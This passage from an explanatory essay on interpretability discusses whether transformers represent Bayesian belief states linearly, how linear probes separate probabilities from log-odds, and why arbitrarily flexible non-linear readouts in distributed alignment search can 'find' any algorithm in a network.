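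One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts without knowing the position in the cycle could see either of these texts:

- After "01", the next digit must be the random one. If the 0 had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed it.
- After "10", there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the 0 was the random digit and a 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and a 1 comes next.

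After both "01" and "10", the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the softmax can't distinguish them. But if the next digit is 0, the sequences become "010", which is certainly followed by 0, and "100", which is certainly followed by 1. A reader who forgot the difference because it didn't affect the next prediction couldn't reliably get the one after it right.

A transformer doesn't have to store such distinctions, because attention can recompute the belief from earlier tokens. Keeping them in the final layer also has no benefit, because after the last attention layer, no later token can read this token's residual stream, which is used only to predict the next token. In earlier layers, training can build up information for later predictions, because errors on later tokens propagate back through attention.

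To test where the beliefs appear, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers and fitted a linear map, with a constant, from activations to the correct belief probabilities. Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal within a triangle. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional final residual stream. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projection collapsed to the centre.

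In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token probabilities, so the output already requires most of this structure. The more informative process emits two random digits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they are the same. The second digit is equally random whether the first was 0 or 1, but a model needs to remember the first to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

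Shai and colleagues found the full belief geometry only when they concatenated the activations from all layers. They did not find it in any single layer, including the final residual stream, where the argument about the last layer suggests it would be missing. Distances between pairs of represented beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. So the network kept distinctions that its next output didn't need, and spread them over several layers.

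Joining the layers gives the linear map many more coordinates, and it has only 36 beliefs to fit. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the network keeps the information than that it stores all of it in one geometric object. Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the beliefs or find a circuit that applies Bayes' rule. Their processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect belief states for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

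Their framework applies to the layers where the log-odds argument does not. The need to predict later tokens explains why the network keeps the information, but the hand-built transformer shows that it doesn't explain why the information is linear.

### Linear in probability or in log-odds?

The linear map in these experiments fits probabilities, whereas the softmax identity concerns log-odds. Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and the next token is 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. If b is the believed probability of A, the probability of a 1 is 0.1 + 0.8b, which is linear in b. But the log-odds of 1 against 0 rise faster as b approaches 1, from 0 at b = 0.5 to 0.85 at b = 0.75 and 2.20 at b = 1.

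If the final activation held only b, a linear output layer could not produce the right probabilities for all values of b. An activation with more dimensions can hold both b and the log-odds, so the Mess3 result doesn't contradict the softmax identity.

It may not add much to it either, because a linear probe can hardly distinguish the two in this range. If b is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the example, a straight-line fit from the log-odds to b has an R² of 0.99, so a network that stored only the log-odds would appear to store b linearly. The difference is much clearer for confident beliefs, since probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 for a state are only 0.01 apart, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. Researchers would need to compare the two fits on beliefs close to certainty to determine which form a network uses.

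### Readouts that can find anything

Even if earlier layers need not be linear, searching them with non-linear tools is a problem, because a powerful enough tool will find a concept whatever the network does.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies this problem for distributed alignment search, the method that located the starting month in Llama. If swapping a subspace between two inputs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts, researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The ordinary method finds the subspace by rotating the activation. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, like the φ that recoded the earlier layer.

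They proved that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that some activation at each layer produces each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order for the steps of the algorithm. Since no two inputs share an activation, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each activation to the values the algorithm would have computed. It can also make each swap produce an activation that gives the desired output.

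Sutter and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and ended as one gave something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which represented the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but with a flexible φ the swaps worked on 100 per cent of test cases in randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task.

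In the largest model, rotations reached a nearly perfect success rate only at the end of training, and their success rose as the model improved at the task. With an eight-layer φ, the success rate was nearly perfect from the start. This is some evidence that training makes the relevant variable linear. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis here but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

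The choice of tool also affects claims about layers. In a small network that checked whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two. With a flexible φ, the difference between layers disappeared. So when a linear search stops finding a variable at some layer, the variable may still be there in another form.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that it will work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible φ on names that weren't in its training set, it failed. Testing on new names is therefore a good way to detect a φ that is just a lookup table. Another is to run the same search on an untrained network.

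Researchers can also restrict a non-linear hypothesis in advance. The onion intervention has to use one fixed formula for every token and sequence, so its success is much more informative than that of an eight-layer φ. For transformers, the computing power of the next layer could set a similar limit. If a readout is no more powerful than one layer of attention and one MLP, works on new inputs and fails on untrained networks, it probably finds something that the network could use.
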